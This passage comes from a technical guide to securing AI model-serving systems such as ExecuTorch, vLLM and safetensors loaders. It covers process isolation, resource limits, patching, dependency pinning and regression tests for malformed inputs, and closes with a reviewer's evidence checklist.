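The format is now well established, and SecurityBrief reports that the PyTorch Foundation has adopted it as a project alongside PyTorch and vLLM. But it covers only the weights. A model may also come with Python code, which is as dangerous as before, and with settings that the serving engine has to validate. The loader also accepts NaN and infinity as weights, and the engine still has to check that each tensor has the shape its kernels require.

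### Isolating the code that reads untrusted data

Some bugs will remain after this work. Cygan and colleagues were convinced that ExecuTorch still contained undiscovered high-severity flaws, and advised developers not to load untrusted models with it until its validation had greatly improved. Isolation limits what an attacker can gain from such a flaw.

File loaders and image or audio decoders should run in their own processes. For an uploaded picture, this could work as follows:

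1. The main server passes the file to a separate decoding process that has no network access, no passwords or keys, and no other client's data.
2. The operating system limits that process's memory and running time, and blocks system calls it doesn't need.
3. The decoder returns the width, the height and the pixels.
4. The main server checks that the dimensions are within its limits and match the number of bytes received.
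5. The server ends the process and starts a new one for the next client.

Step 4 is necessary because an attacker who has taken over the decoder controls everything it returns. If the two processes share memory, the server should copy the dimensions before checking them. Otherwise, the decoder could change them after the check but before the server uses them.

A process that only reads a file doesn't need GPU access, and granting it exposes the vendor's driver to attack. The driver is a large piece of native code with flaws of its own. The server can check an uploaded model's tensors on the CPU and start GPU work only if they pass.

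Compute kernels are harder to isolate. Clients share a batch, so an out-of-bounds read can reach other clients' data no matter how well the engine is separated from the rest of the machine. Each uploader's sandbox therefore needs its own engine. Containers are convenient for this, but they share the host's Linux kernel, and a flaw in that kernel may let an attacker escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is a stronger barrier between users who don't trust each other.

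### Limits, unused features and patches

Owners should switch off every feature that their clients don't need, such as vLLM's support for precomputed embeddings. They should then try each address and port from outside without a key, because the configuration file may not match what is actually blocked.

Software developers can find it hard to choose limits that suit everyone. ExecuTorch's developers fixed 37 of the 42 findings completely, but two of the five that remain involve memory. The loader still has no maximum for the memory a model may request, and the developers haven't agreed on a maximum number of dimensions for one of its components. The owner of a service knows which models it runs and can choose limits more easily. If the largest legitimate model needs 20 GB to load, the owner can limit the loading process to 25 GB and have the operating system stop it if it uses more.

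Running time needs a limit too. ExecuTorch now counts the instructions a model carries out and stops at a fixed maximum. That doesn't prevent an endless loop inside XNNPACK, a separate library of fast CPU operators. The loop is another unfixed finding, which ExecuTorch's developers didn't fix because the fault is in someone else's code. The owner can still end any loading process that runs for too long.

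System owners need to install patches quickly, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. OSTIF, the non-profit that commissioned the ExecuTorch audit, urged users afterwards to move to the latest release. To update promptly, owners need a list of the exact version of every component, including copies of PyTorch inside container images, and a way to restart machines a few at a time. If the update has to wait, switching off the affected feature is often a reasonable stopgap.

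Dahlgren and colleagues found that most of the Python packages listed for safetensors had no required version, so an installer could choose an old release with known flaws. Requiring an exact version of each package prevents this, but it also blocks security updates. An owner who does this therefore needs a tool that automatically reports vulnerable versions and proposes replacements.

An update can also remove a protection. For example, vLLM relied on a check in PyTorch, which stopped running by default after a PyTorch update. The test recommended for that case sends an invalid tensor, and owners can add other malformed inputs, such as a model file with a false length or a safetensors header with a repeated name. The repeated name is worth testing because safetensors relies on another project's JSON reader to reject it, and that behaviour could change.

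These tests should run on the exact program that will go into service, after every change to a dependency, compiler or build option. Each should pass only if the service returns the expected error and then answers a normal request correctly. Every repair should add tests, starting with one for the input that exposed the flaw.

### A checklist for reviewers

Someone who has to judge whether a service is secure can ask for specific evidence at each step.

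| Step | Evidence that should satisfy a reviewer | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whose data is untrusted | a list of every input, who controls it and the first native code that uses it | a statement that the service is internal |
| Check sizes and indices | for each allocation and memory access, the line that guarantees it is safe in the release build | a large number of checks, or checks that only debug builds contain |
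| Handle bad values | a test showing that a malformed request gets an error while other clients' requests continue | a test showing only that memory stayed intact |
| Search for bugs | coverage reports, the sanitizers used, and results for loaders, kernels and overlapping requests | "no crashes" after a certain number of hours |
| Repair bugs | a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one, and a search for the same mistake elsewhere | a closed report or a version number |
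| Build the program | the full compiler commands for the released files, including libraries that arrived ready-made | a recommended list of options in the documentation |
| Choose languages and formats | a list of the `unsafe` blocks and native libraries that untrusted data can reach | the fact that the main program is in Rust or Python |
| Isolate risky code | an attempt from inside the sandbox to reach the network, secrets and other clients' files, with each attempt blocked | the presence of a container |
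| Limit resources | a small request that expands to a huge size, which the service refuses before allocating the memory | a limit on upload size or on requests per minute |
| Switch off unused features | a scan from outside, without a key, that finds only the intended addresses | a configuration file |
| Apply patches | dates showing how long recent fixes took to reach every machine | a policy that promises fast updates |
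| Watch for changed defaults | malformed inputs that run automatically after every update, with the latest results | a habit of reading release notes |
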